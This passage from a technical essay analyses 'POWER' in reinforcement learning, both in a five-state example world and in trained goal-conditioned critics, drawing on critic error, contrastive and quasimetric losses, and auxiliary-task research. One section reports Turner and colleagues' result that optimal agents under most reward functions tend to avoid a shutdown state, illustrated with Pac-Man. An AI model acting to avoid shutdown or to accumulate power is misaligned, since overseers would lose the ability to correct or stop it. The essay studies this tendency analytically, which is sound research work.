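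(1 − γ) r_H + γ max(r_H, r_B, r_C, r_D)

from going to H and then settling in the best place available there. Averaging over the rewards gives

POWER(A, γ) = 2/3 + γ(1 + γ)/12

As γ goes to 0, only the next step counts. An agent in A can stay there or move to H, so A's value approaches 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. As γ goes to 1, the step spent in H stops affecting the value, so A's value approaches 5/6, the same as H's. A's value is 0.73 at γ = 0.5 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9.

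This curve is smooth, and Turner and colleagues prove that something similar holds in any finite world. POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, which means that a change in γ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For A the multiple is 1/4. Turner and colleagues also bound the difference in POWER between two states that can each reach the other in one step. The gap between H and A is (1 − γ)(2 + γ)/12, which is at most a quarter of that bound. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.01, so no two such states can differ in POWER by more than that.

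At γ = 1, the route no longer affects POWER, which depends only on the set of recurrent state distributions, the long-run shares of time that the agent could spend in each state. From A or H, the agent can end up spending all its time in any one of the five places, but from D only in D. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's set contains a copy of another's, the first has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 under most relabellings of the rewards. By continuity, a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 also holds for every γ close enough to 1.

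The conclusion about shutdown comes from a corollary for agents that maximise their average reward per step. If such an agent could stay for ever either in a given state or somewhere else, then under most relabellings, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in that state. This applies even to harmless states, so a robot will tend not to idle for ever at the exact centre of a room, though it may well cross the centre on its way to another spot. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, treating the "game over" screen as a state without an exit. One move leads into a ghost, while the other directions keep thousands of lasting patterns available, so most reward functions favour the other directions, even though few reward functions resemble the game's own score.

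It is less clear how far this tendency applies to an agent that discounts the future. The continuity result covers POWER but not the probability that an action is optimal, and Turner and colleagues leave the link between the discounted and undiscounted cases to future work. At γ = 0 the tendency can vanish. In their main example, the agent chooses between a smaller region and a larger one. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to prefer either.

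Their example in which seeking POWER is a detour also depends on discounting. The action with more POWER keeps three lasting places open, while the other leads more directly to two of them. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward never loses by taking the first action. With any discounting, the shorter route is better whenever one of the two shared places is best, which happens two times out of three, although the loss from the detour shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. The first action still has more POWER because POWER is an average, and a large gain in a third of cases can outweigh small losses in the rest. POWER and the probability that an action is optimal agree at forks where the branches lead to entirely separate sets of lasting patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

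### Averaging distances instead of values

Averaging the distances directly would avoid the choice of a discount factor. The mean distance to the five goals is 0.8 steps from H, 1.4 from a room, and infinite from D. A single unreachable goal makes the mean infinite, even among a thousand goals, whereas it only adds a zero to the discounted average.

Since V = γ^d, raising γ to the mean distance gives the geometric mean of the values, whereas the average goal-reaching value is their arithmetic mean. For a room at γ = 0.9, the two are nearly equal, at 0.863 and 0.866. For D, the arithmetic mean is 0.2 but the geometric mean is 0, because a single zero value is enough to make a geometric mean zero.

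In practice a trained network outputs a finite distance for every state-goal pair, so a state's mean distance depends on how large a number the network gives to unreachable goals. Suppose state P is one step from nine of its ten goals and can never reach the tenth, while state Q is thirty steps from all ten. If an unreachable goal counts as 100 steps away, P averages 10.9 and looks better than Q. If it counts as 1,000, P averages 100.9 and looks worse. The ranking switches at 291 steps. Discounted values involve the same judgement, since Q overtakes P once γ exceeds about 0.996, but the designer chooses γ explicitly. Bloch and colleagues describe summing inverse distances instead, which needs no number for unreachable goals because they contribute zero. This sum is 4 for H, 2.5 for a room and 0 for D.

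The problem arises in practice for critics that learn undiscounted distances. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) train a network whose distances can depend on direction but always obey the triangle inequality. Training increases the distances between states and goals, while constraints on short movements limit them. An earlier method required the distance across each observed step to be at most 1. Yamada and colleagues instead estimate which displacements the agent can achieve in a fixed number of steps. They then require the best of these displacements to reduce the distance to the goal by exactly the time elapsed. The longer window matters for a car, which cannot move sideways at any instant but can end up to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing.

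A chain of short movements limits the distance between its two ends. No chain leads from D to H, so nothing would limit that distance. The learned value would depend on the network, the length of training and a transform that the method applies to its distances. This issue doesn't arise in the published tests, because they use mazes where a robot can go back the way it came.

### Long horizons and accumulated error

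Undiscounted distances and discount factors near 1 both require the critic to make accurate predictions about the distant future. Designers often have little choice but to use them, because lower discount factors make distant goals nearly worthless. Even at γ = 0.99, a goal 2,000 steps away has a discounted value of about two billionths, and some standard robot tasks last 4,000 steps. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) calls lowering the discount factor infeasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, and notes that raising it makes bias accumulate in the learned values.

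Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured that accumulation in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They used a combination lock, a line of N states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the correct values are known. One learner updated each state's value estimate using the estimate for the next state, and another used the estimate for the state 64 steps later. Their training errors were similar, but for locks of up to 4,096 states the one-step learner's values were much further from the correct ones, and the error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

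Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* how a small training error can hide a large value error. Let ε_t be the critic's error at step t along a route, and let e_t be the mismatch between its estimate there and the reward plus its estimate at the next step. Then e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}. If the value at the end of the route is known, adding these up gives

ε_0 = e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{N−1}

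Training reduces the average squared mismatch, e_t², but the error at the start is the sum of the mismatches over all N steps. If they are random and largely unrelated, the typical error is √(N × training loss), so a mismatch of 0.1 per step gives an error of 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000. If the mismatches all have the same sign, the errors are 10 and 1,000 instead. Discounting limits the sum to roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999.

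In the paper's experiment, the error grew more than the square-root rule predicts. Going from 512 to 4,096 states should multiply the error by about 2.8 if the training loss stays the same. On clean data, the one-step learner's error grew by three orders of magnitude, so the mismatches must also have become larger or more alike.

Looking further ahead shortens the chain, but mistakes in the recorded actions that are skipped over then distort the critic's estimates. Xu and colleagues extend an update through a recorded action only when the critic's value for that action is at least as high as for the best of several sampled alternatives. With the same number of training targets, this method had an average success rate of 74 per cent on six robot tasks, compared with 49 per cent for a learner that always looked eight steps ahead. However, 77 per cent of its updates used only the next state.

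Jeon and Lee address the chain by learning short journeys before the longer ones built from them. They tested this on locks in which any state could be the goal, and measured the error over pairs at least half the lock apart. With 2,048 states, the 64-step learner was wrong by 9.10 steps on average, and their method was wrong by 9.14 steps when it learned journeys in random order. When it learned the short ones first, its error stayed roughly flat as the locks grew. In a large maze with a simulated humanoid, learning the long journeys first instead cut success from 93 to 18 per cent.

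*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that shorter horizons can remove the information needed to find the best policy. No remedy yet solves the hardest tasks. With a billion recorded steps, none of Park and colleagues' methods mastered all four of their benchmarks, and Jeon and Lee's method succeeds at arranging eight cubes 5 per cent of the time.

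### Reading power off an imperfect critic

An average error of nine steps is small for journeys that average about 1,365 steps, but it is fifteen times the gap in mean distance between H and a room. Discounting doesn't help, because as γ approaches 1, the true difference between mutually reachable neighbours shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, while the critic has more steps over which to accumulate error. A long-horizon critic is therefore poorly suited to ranking states by how central they are.

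Averaging over many goals cancels unrelated errors, but Xu and colleagues' sum shows why many errors will be related. Every route out of A starts with the step to H, so the mismatch on that step enters A's distance to each of the other four goals. If the critic underestimates this step by more than three-quarters of a step for all four goals, A appears more central than H. An error at a bottleneck would thus make all the states behind it look more or less powerful than they are. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models errors that grow in proportion to distance, which would make the averages noisiest for remote states.

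A critic with a long horizon is slow to learn which states are dead ends, even though the large true gap in value should make them easier to spot. Suppose the critic starts with a wrong positive value for reaching B from the dead end D. The agent stays in D and receives no reward, so each full update replaces the estimate with γ times itself. The error halves after about 7 updates at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1 it never shrinks. While the error remains, D looks more powerful than it is.

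When actions have random results, methods that join short journeys into long ones value the luckiest paths in the data, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out. This bias can also hide dead ends. *Transitive RL* (2025) leaves open whether such a method can learn unbiased values in random worlds. Raising γ toward 1 shrinks the error as long as every outcome still leads to the goal. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a place one step or ten steps from the goal. The value of the lucky outcome exceeds the true value by 0.25 at γ = 0.9 but by only 0.04 at γ = 0.99. If the slower outcome were instead a fall into D, the method would still learn 0.98 at γ = 0.99, because no recorded path that falls into D ever reaches the goal, but the true value would be 0.49. The error no longer shrinks as γ approaches 1, and states where such actions are available would look far more powerful than they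 are.

Some critics cannot detect a loss of power because their inputs omit the information that would show it. Yamada and colleagues' distances reached 89 per cent success in a large humanoid maze where the agent had to combine short recorded paths, compared with 63 and 3 per cent for two earlier methods of the same family. But the network that estimates these distances takes only the goal-relevant coordinates as input, which in a maze means position, so a robot lying on its back gets the same distances as one standing in the same place.

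## What trained goal-conditioned critics contain

The values in the five-state world are exact, but a trained critic only estimates values. Whether it can hold a goal-agnostic component, and what that component measures, depends on its training loss and how its network combines state and goal.

### From many value functions to one

In *Structure in the Space of Value Functions* (2002), Foster and Dayan fitted a mixture model to the value functions of many goals in the same environment. According to *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015), the model learned its components without supervision and recombined them to give the values for a particular goal. The components could only predict constants, which proved too limited, so Foster and Dayan added an ordinary table of states and goals in their experiments.

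Schaul and colleagues used neural networks instead. They start from a table of values with one row per state and one column per goal, like the one for the five-state world, and train in two stages:

1. Find a short list of numbers for each row and another for each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list is close to the entry where they meet. The length of the lists is the rank of the factorisation.
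2. Train one network to produce the row's list from the state and a second to produce the column's list from the goal.

The dot product of the two outputs then estimates the value for any pair, including a state and a goal that never occurred together in the data. In a small gridworld with lava, training this way was about ten times faster than training both networks at once on the values themselves. In a maze of four connected rooms, Schaul and colleagues found that the policies became optimal at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling as the rank rose. A greedy policy only needs the right ordering of neighbouring states, and a few factors were enough for that.

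### The first factor

With a rank of three in the four-room maze, the first factor appeared to separate the inside from the corners, and the other two together appeared to encode the agent's room.

The first factor looks like a goal-agnostic component, because a corner is a poor starting point for most goals. For example, in an open five-by-five-cell room with moves in four directions and γ = 0.9, the average goal-reaching value is 0.78 from the centre and 0.67 from a corner.

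A similar factor appears in the five-state world. The best one-factor approximation multiplies together a number for the state, a number for the goal and a common scale. The goal numbers are almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. The state numbers are 0.52 for H, 0.49 for each room and 0.11 for D. Every product is within 0.04 of its row average, so this factor is very nearly the average goal-reaching value.

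There are two reasons for caution. First, a table with no negative entries always has a best single factor with no negative numbers, so some factor common to all goals is guaranteed. If D is removed, the state numbers are still 0.52 and 0.49, but they hardly distinguish one state from another. Second, mixing the factors together and undoing the mixing on the goal side leaves every value in the table unchanged, so which factor looks like "inside against corners" depends partly on the algorithm.

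Schaul and colleagues did not average their values over goals or compare such an average with the first factor, so the link between the two is an inference. They also did not study whether the factor affects where an agent goes. Their four-room maze lacks the one-way doors that make the shared part large in the five-state world.

In a one-room lava world, a critic trained on a random half of the goals gave useful values for the other half. A harder test used the four-room maze, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. Policy quality there was 24 per cent, give or take 8, which is better than chance but far from optimal. The test included no comparison with a critic that ignores the goal, so it is hard to tell how much of the 24 per cent came from knowing which places are good in general.

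Schaul and colleagues trained 150 separate value functions in the video game Ms Pacman, each for eating one particular pellet. They built a single critic from 29 of these and compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values learned separately for those pellets. The two sets of values looked similar, but they compared them by eye, and they describe their other evidence from the game as preliminary.

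### Dot products

Many later critics kept the dot product. If V(s, g) = φ(s)·ψ(g), then averaging over goals gives

average over g of V(s, g) = φ(s)·ψ̄

where ψ̄ is the average of the goal vectors. The average goal-reaching value is therefore the same linear function of the state vector everywhere, and anyone with a trained critic of this shape can compute it cheaply. Unlike the individual factors, it does not change when the factors are mixed.

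These critics also have more than enough dimensions for a state-only term, since the additive split m + a(s) + b(g) needs only two. It is the inner product of the state vector (m + a(s), 1) and the goal vector (1, b(g)). A low-rank critic that minimises squared error will fit the state-only part early if that part accounts for most of the variation, as it does in the five-state world.

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. For B, the distances are 1 from H, 2 from A, 0 from B itself, 2 from C and infinity from D. This list corresponds to B's column in the discounted table. Averaging the lists over the five goals gives each state's mean distance to the goals, so the goal descriptions also contain information about starting states.

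Park and colleagues prove that these lists contain enough information for an optimal policy, and that two observations of the same underlying state get the same list even if they differ in irrelevant noise. In practice, they train a dot-product critic and give its goal vector to a separately trained policy, which consistently improved results across 20 simulated tasks. However, according to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), every known method of this type concatenates the state and the goal vector and feeds them to a standard network. Such a network can compute any function of the state alone, so a well-designed goal vector does not prevent the policy from having a preference that depends only on the state.

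### Distances

Other critics output a distance. In *TLDR* (2024), the temporal distance between two states is the length of the difference between their vectors. This distance is the same in both directions, so a state's average as a start must equal its average as a goal. In the five-state world, D's two averages are 0.2 and 0.866, so a symmetric critic cannot represent both.

A quasimetric drops the symmetry. The distance from a state to itself is still zero, and a detour is never shorter than the direct distance (the triangle inequality). One common network, the Metric Residual Network, builds its distances from terms of the form

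max(0, x_s − x_g)

where x_s and x_g are the same coordinate of the two vectors. Suppose this coordinate is 10 for D and 0 everywhere else. It then adds 10 to the distance from D to any other place and nothing to the distance into D. One coordinate is enough to store a toll for leaving D that applies to every goal except D itself.

The rules also limit the errors a critic can make. It cannot add an arbitrary amount a(s) to every distance from s, because the distance from s to itself must be zero. It can add h(s) − h(g) to the distance from s to g, for some function h, as long as no distance becomes negative, because the h terms for an intermediate state cancel in the triangle inequality. Suppose training caps the distance across each recorded step at 1, and the data contain steps from H to A and from A to H. If the true distances are 1 both ways, the caps require h(H) ≤ h(A) and h(A) ≤ h(H),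 so the two are equal. This kind of error can therefore remain only between states that the data do not connect in both directions.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, relate the distance to the optimal value by

d((s, a), g) = log V*(g, g) − log Q*(s, a, g)

An occupancy value is the first-arrival value multiplied by V*(g, g), the value of already being at the goal, so the average of e^−d over goals is a first-arrival average even though training uses occupancy.

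Myers and colleagues' method, temporal metric distillation, starts with the distances implied by the recorded behaviour and adds constraints that shrink them toward the optimal ones. One constraint is that the distance from s to the pair (s, a) must be zero for every action a, because choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s to g is then at most the distance from (s, a) to g for every action. The value of s is therefore at least that of its best action, without an explicit search over actions. Myers and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions. Comparisons with average optimal value need these optimal distances, because that average uses the best policy for each goal.

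*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network and the zero-distance constraint but updates each estimate from a waypoint several steps further along the recorded path. Its guarantee is weaker, because the resulting policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour for every state and goal but need not be optimal.

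### What contrastive losses determine

Here, f(s, a, g) is a contrastive critic's score, p(g | s, a) is the scaled occupancy value (the chance of finding the agent in g at a random future moment), and p(g) is the distribution of the random states used as negative examples. Three versions of the contrastive loss leave different parts of the score undetermined.

The first is binary classification, in which the critic judges each pair separately. For a given s, a and g, true examples occur in proportion to p(g | s, a) and random ones in proportion to p(g). The best classifier matches those odds, so

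f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Nothing can be added to this without making some judgement worse.

In the second version, the critic receives one state-action pair and must pick the true future from several candidate goals. A softmax divides e^f for each candidate by the sum of e^f over all candidates. Adding any function c(s, a) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the loss does not change. In the third version, the critic receives one goal and must pick the state-action pair that led to it, so adding any function of the goal does not change the loss.

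| Loss | What it leaves free | Average score over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Nothing | Determined |
| Softmax over goals | Any function of state and action | Undetermined |
| Softmax over state-action pairs | Any function of the goal | Determined up to one constant |
| Softmax over state-action pairs, with a quasimetric | Nothing | Determined |

Myers and colleagues begin training as described in the last row. A quasimetric fixes the free function of the goal because the distance from a goal to itself must be zero.

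Published derivations support the first two rows. The arbitrary term c(s, a) that Eysenbach and colleagues had to penalise comes from the softmax over goals, and their optimum for the binary loss is the one above. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gives the same ratio for the binary loss, written as the action value divided by a constant that may depend on the state and the goal but not on the action. In the derivation, that constant depends only on the goal. The difference doesn't affect the choice of action in a given state, but a constant that varied with the state would change the average over goals.

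For the binary loss, the average over goals has a simple form:

average over g of f*(s, a, g) = −KL(p(g) ‖ p(g | s, a))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The average of f* is therefore never positive, and it is highest when the agent's likely future covers the goals in the same proportions as the goal distribution. It varies between states even though the critic describes a fixed mixture of policies and every row of a successor representation has the same total. When episodes never end, that constant total makes the average of e^f* equal to 1 in every state, but the average of f* can still differ because the logarithm is taken before averaging.

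In the five-state world with equally likely goals, a critic that ignores actions gives these averages:

| Behaviour in the data | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −0.27 | −0.22 | −∞ |
| Shortest route to a random goal, then stay | −0.02 | −0.03 | −∞ |

With random data, the goal-agnostic component of a contrastive critic ranks the rooms above the hub, as the random agent's first-arrival values did. With skilled data, the order is H, the rooms, then D, matching POWER. So this component becomes a better guide to power as the agent supplying the data learns to reach its goals.

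A network cannot output −∞, and the finite score it outputs instead matters when goals come from the data. Suppose the random states come from walks of 1,000 random moves, which spend almost all their time in D. H's average is then −0.68, and D's is higher unless the critic scores goals that are unreachable from D below about −63, far lower than a classifier needs to be almost certain. A contrastive critic trained on such data could therefore give the dead end the highest average score.

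Korniak and colleagues measured how often a critic scored the true future highest among the futures in a batch. On a task with one cube, a critic given the state but not the action did so about 57 per cent of the time, and adding the action raised this by about 4.5 percentage points. This shows that the differences between actions, which are all that a policy uses in a given state, are a small part of what the critic learns, so even a small unwanted c(s, a) could interfere with them. The experiment does not measure the goal-agnostic component, because the critic without actions still compares states with goals.

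That risk depends on the training setup. Korniak and colleagues use the binary loss in their tests on recorded data, which leaves no such term. When the agent collects its own data, they use the softmax over goals with a penalty that discourages the term.

### Benchmark scores

OGBench is a standard set of simulated tasks in which agents learn to reach goals from recorded data. Myers and colleagues report these success rates in per cent. In the "stitch" tasks, the agent has to combine short recorded paths into longer ones.

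| Task | Contrastive, dot product | Earlier quasimetric | Temporal metric distillation | Implicit value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 36.2 | 18.0 | 68.5 | 12.3 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 1.5 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Ant, large maze, full paths | 82.7 | 74.6 | 81.5 | 15.7 |
| Point, maze with random teleports, stitch | 4.1 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 44.4 |

Temporal metric distillation has its largest lead where paths must be combined, and none in the maze with full paths. In the maze with teleports, it beats the two related methods but does worse than implicit value learning, which uses an ordinary network rather than a distance. Zheng and colleagues' multistep method scores 26.5 per cent on the giant humanoid maze, but zero when its waypoints are only one step ahead. After training on paths only four metres long, it was the only method they tested that succeeded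 in an even larger maze, which can take 4,000 steps to cross. On a real robot arm, it could place up to four objects in sequence, although the recorded data contained only single placements.

The ranking is different in manipulation tasks. On the cube tasks with clean data, Korniak and colleagues list average scores of 29 per cent for a contrastive critic and 1 per cent for the earlier quasimetric method. None of the methods they compared could arrange four cubes. They also gave the critic a short sequence of actions instead of one. The relative gain in success over the standard contrastive method was 31.7 per cent on recorded manipulation data and 93.1 per cent when agents collected their own data.

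A critic could do well on these tasks even if its goal-agnostic component is wrong. If the critic takes the action as an input, an error that depends only on the state does not change which action scores highest. But anyone who used the critic to estimate the average goal-reaching value of each state would rank the states wrongly.

### False hills in the value map

State-only errors affect behaviour if the agent chooses its next move by comparing the values of the states it could move to. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied errors that trap such an agent. They call a state a T-local optimum if its estimated value is higher than that of every other state reachable in one step, even though a better state exists elsewhere. If the agent can remain in that state, it will, and it won't reach its goal.

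They prove that under optimal goal-conditioned values, no state other than the goal has a higher value than all its neighbours. Under the first-arrival convention, the value of any state other than the goal is γ times the average value of the next state under the best action. If that value is positive, some next state must have a higher one, and if it is zero, no neighbour's value can be lower. Any such trap in a trained critic is therefore an estimation error.

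To see how often this happens, they let simulated agents explore out of curiosity for 200,000 steps in each of four environments and trained value functions on the recordings. In a large maze, one learned value function had a false peak in a corner, where an agent that moved to the highest-valued neighbour got stuck. The estimates also had broad hills along the best routes to several goals, which the true values do not have. Attempts that avoided T-local optima were more likely to succeed in every environment except a pushing task that needs little planning.

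A state-only error can create the same trap for many goals. In the five-state world, an agent in A needs to move to H for every goal except A. H's value is higher than A's by 0.1 when the goal is H and by 0.09 when it is B, C or D. If the critic overestimated A's value by slightly more than 0.1 for every goal, the agent would stay in A for all five. Smaller errors are enough when the goal is far away, because the true differences shrink with distance. At γ = 0.9, neighbouring states 49 and 50 steps from the goal differ in value by less than 0.0006.

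Bagatella and Martius reduce the problem in two ways. Planning several steps ahead lets the agent get past narrow false local maxima in the value estimates. For wider ones, they build a graph from recorded states and replace long-range estimates with products of short-range estimates along its edges. Together, the two methods clearly raised success rates on two tasks that need long plans, navigating the large maze and pressing buttons in the right order.

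They examine the learned maps one goal at a time, so they do not show whether the same hills appear for every goal. The trap they illustrate is in a corner, one of the worst places from which to reach other goals. An agent drawn there by a faulty critic would move away from power in the sense of average goal-reaching value.

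## Auxiliary value predictions and shared representations

An agent with only one task can still learn to make predictions about others. If these predictions shape network layers that the main task also uses, the agent could learn which states offer many options, even if nobody trained it to pursue goals.

### Many predictions from one stream

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) extended value functions to predict things other than reward. A general value function consists of a policy, a signal that replaces the reward, a termination function that gives the chance that the prediction ends in each state, and a terminal reward that counts when it ends. The prediction can end while the agent carries on. With a signal of 1 per move and a terminal reward of 0, the value function can predict how many more moves a game will last. With the same signal, it can predict how long a robot will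 stay upright.

Goal-reaching also fits this form. The signal is 0, the terminal reward is 1 at g and 0 elsewhere, and the prediction ends with probability 1 at g and probability 1 − γ in any other state. Under the best policy in a deterministic world, the value d steps from g is γ^(d−1), which is the first-arrival value divided by γ.

Sutton and colleagues' Horde architecture consists of many small learners, called demons, that each estimate one general value function. Some demons evaluate a given policy, and others learn the best policy for their own reward signal. They share a robot's stream of experience and the features computed from its sensors, but each has its own weights. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so each demon learns from the short stretches when the robot's actions match that demon's policy. One demon's estimate can also serve as another's terminal reward,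 so a demon could predict the average goal-reaching value of the place where a route ends.

*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that a mobile robot had already learned thousands of general value functions in real time, but only for one policy at a time. Horde's designers fix its features in advance, so learning more predictions cannot change what the features represent.

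### Letting the predictions shape the network

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, let the extra predictions change the features. Their agent, UNREAL, has one network body that processes the screen images and keeps a memory of what the agent has seen. Some of the output layers, or heads, on this body choose actions and estimate value for the main task, and others learn auxiliary tasks. Training minimises the main loss plus the weighted auxiliary losses, so the loss from every head changes the shared body.

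The main auxiliary task is pixel control. Jaderberg and colleagues divide the central part of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid, and for each cell the agent learns the value of acting to change that cell's pixels as much as possible. The other two tasks are to predict the next reward from three recent frames and to train the main value function further on stored experience. The agent never acts on the pixel-control policies, which serve only to train the shared layers of the network. Auxiliary heads have no effect on how an agent acts after training, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, but the features they helped to form remain in use.

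### Which features many predictions produce

In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) consider a network with K features, where each head is a weighted sum of those features. They prove that the best features span the K leading principal components of the value functions that the heads have to predict. The first component is the single pattern across states that best fits all the value functions when it is rescaled separately for each one.

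Suppose each state has its own head, which predicts discounted visits to that state under the random policy. The targets are then the columns of the successor matrix M, and the components are the leading left singular vectors of M. Researchers call these vectors proto-value functions.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, get to the same directions by following temporal-difference learning through time:

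1. Let Φ be the table of features, with one row per state. Head m has weights w_m and predicts the value of a random signal r_m under a policy with transition matrix P, so its estimates are Φw_m.
2. Each head pushes the features towards its own target, which changes them at the rate Σ_m (r_m + γPΦw_m − Φw_m)w_mᵀ.
3. Hold the heads at their random initial weights and let their number grow without limit. With suitable scaling, the sum of w_m w_mᵀ becomes the identity matrix and the sum of r_m w_mᵀ becomes a table Z of random numbers. The features then change at the rate −(I − γP)Φ + Z.
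4. Learning stops at Φ = (I − γP)^−1 Z = MZ, so each feature is the value function of a random reward. If the signals are independent across states, with mean zero and equal variance, the features vary most along the leading left singular vector of M.

The remaining error shrinks at a different rate along each eigenvector of P. It shrinks most slowly along the constant vector, at the rate 1 − γ. Late in training, the error is therefore nearly the same in every state and carries no information about power.

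One might conclude that the leading feature is also nearly constant when episodes never end, since every row of M has the same total. That is right when P is symmetric, and in the limit as γ approaches 1 if the agent settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. In other cases it can be badly wrong, because equal row totals make the constant vector an eigenvector of M, while the features follow its singular vectors. For the five-state world, at γ = 0.9 unless stated and scaled so that H scores 1, the leading pattern is:

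| What the heads predict | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy, world without D | 1 | 0.95 | – |
| Random policy | 1 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| Random policy, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Random policy, door ends the episode | 1 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Best policy for each goal, fitted heads | 1 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Best policy for each goal, fixed random heads | 1 | 0.90 | 1.61 |

The dead end, D, scores highest under the random policy because an agent there collects the same signal at every step, so its total varies most across random signals. From H the agent passes through several states, and their signals partly cancel. A feature like this marks D strongly, but it ranks the states in the opposite order from power. If going through the door ends the episode, D's value is zero and the pattern resembles survival.

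When the policies are goal-seeking, the result depends on the heads. If each head can fit its own target, the theorem of Bellemare and colleagues applies to the optimal values, and the leading feature is the first factor of the five-state value table. As shown earlier, that factor is close to average goal-reaching value. For fixed random heads, Lyle and Rowland prove that predictions about several policies affect the features as though the agent were following the average of those policies. Extending their argument to the five goals, with a reward for each step spent at the goal, gives the last row of the table. The average policy never ends, and it wanders into D as the random policy does.

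Lyle and Rowland suggest starting the heads for different policies in orthogonal subspaces so that the policies do not blend. Neither theory fully covers real networks, whose heads and body are trained together. In a four-room gridworld with no rewards, a feature trained alongside its heads first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms and later became jagged, whereas fixed heads produce smooth patterns.

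### Three levels of evidence

Experiments on shared features could establish three different things about power:

1. Power is decodable, meaning that someone can compute a state's average goal-reaching value from its features.
2. The main value estimate uses that information, so that changing it in the features changes the estimate.
3. The agent behaves differently because of it.

The first level is easy to reach. If every state has different features, a flexible enough decoder can recover any property of a state, including properties the agent never uses. Testing with a simple decoder, such as a weighted sum of the features, is stricter.

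The third level requires a reason for the main task to rely on the shared pattern, and one possible reason is a shortage of features. Suppose an agent's goal is A and its value estimate can use only the leading feature from the fifth row of the table. The closest fit, weighting all states equally, gives 0.91 for H, 0.86 for each room and 0.20 for D, so an agent in A would leave its goal for H. Adding a second feature does not help, because the three rooms still get the same value. With the best four features, the estimate can distinguish the rooms, and the agent stays in A. If the single feature came from the random policy instead, the estimate would be 0.88 for D and 0.51 for H, and the agent would walk from H into the dead end.

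### Experiments with auxiliary predictions

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game in which agents collect fruit, find their way through mazes and tag opponents. UNREAL's average score was 87 per cent of an expert human's, compared with 54 per cent for the same agent without auxiliary tasks, and its median was 92 per cent, compared with 45. UNREAL matched the plain agent's best score with about a tenth of the experience. On 57 Atari games its median score was 250 per cent of human performance.

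They also compared pixel control with other uses of the same images on three maze levels. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them. Reconstructing the image worked worst, and lowered the final score below the plain agent's. What the extra heads learn therefore affects behaviour. This is evidence at the third level for the features as a whole, but none of the tests isolates information about power. Pixel control may be related to power, since an agent that can change many parts of its view probably has room to move, but it would also reward the agent for looking at flickering walls.

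*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conjectures that too much weight on pixel control could bias the features and lead an agent to seek out highly random states. That would be a default preference produced by an auxiliary task, but the paper does not test the conjecture.

Bellemare and colleagues compared sets of auxiliary predictions in a four-room gridworld with 104 states. They trained networks with 16 features on one value function, on the values of 1,000 random fixed policies, or on 1,000 adversarial value functions. They made each adversarial value function by giving every state a random weight between −1 and 1 and finding the policy that maximises the weighted sum of the states' values. Such a policy moves toward the reward from some states and avoids it from others.

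Features trained on one value function captured the distance to the goal and little else. Features trained on random policies were worse, because nearly all of those policies avoid the goal. Features trained on the adversarial functions picked out rooms and the paths between distant places. When a learner then had to find a good policy using only the pretrained features, those from a single value function failed, even when there were more of them. The adversarial features did about as well as proto-value functions. The main value estimate had no other source of information about the state, so it must have used the features. Bellemare and colleagues did not look for a feature that ranks states by their options.

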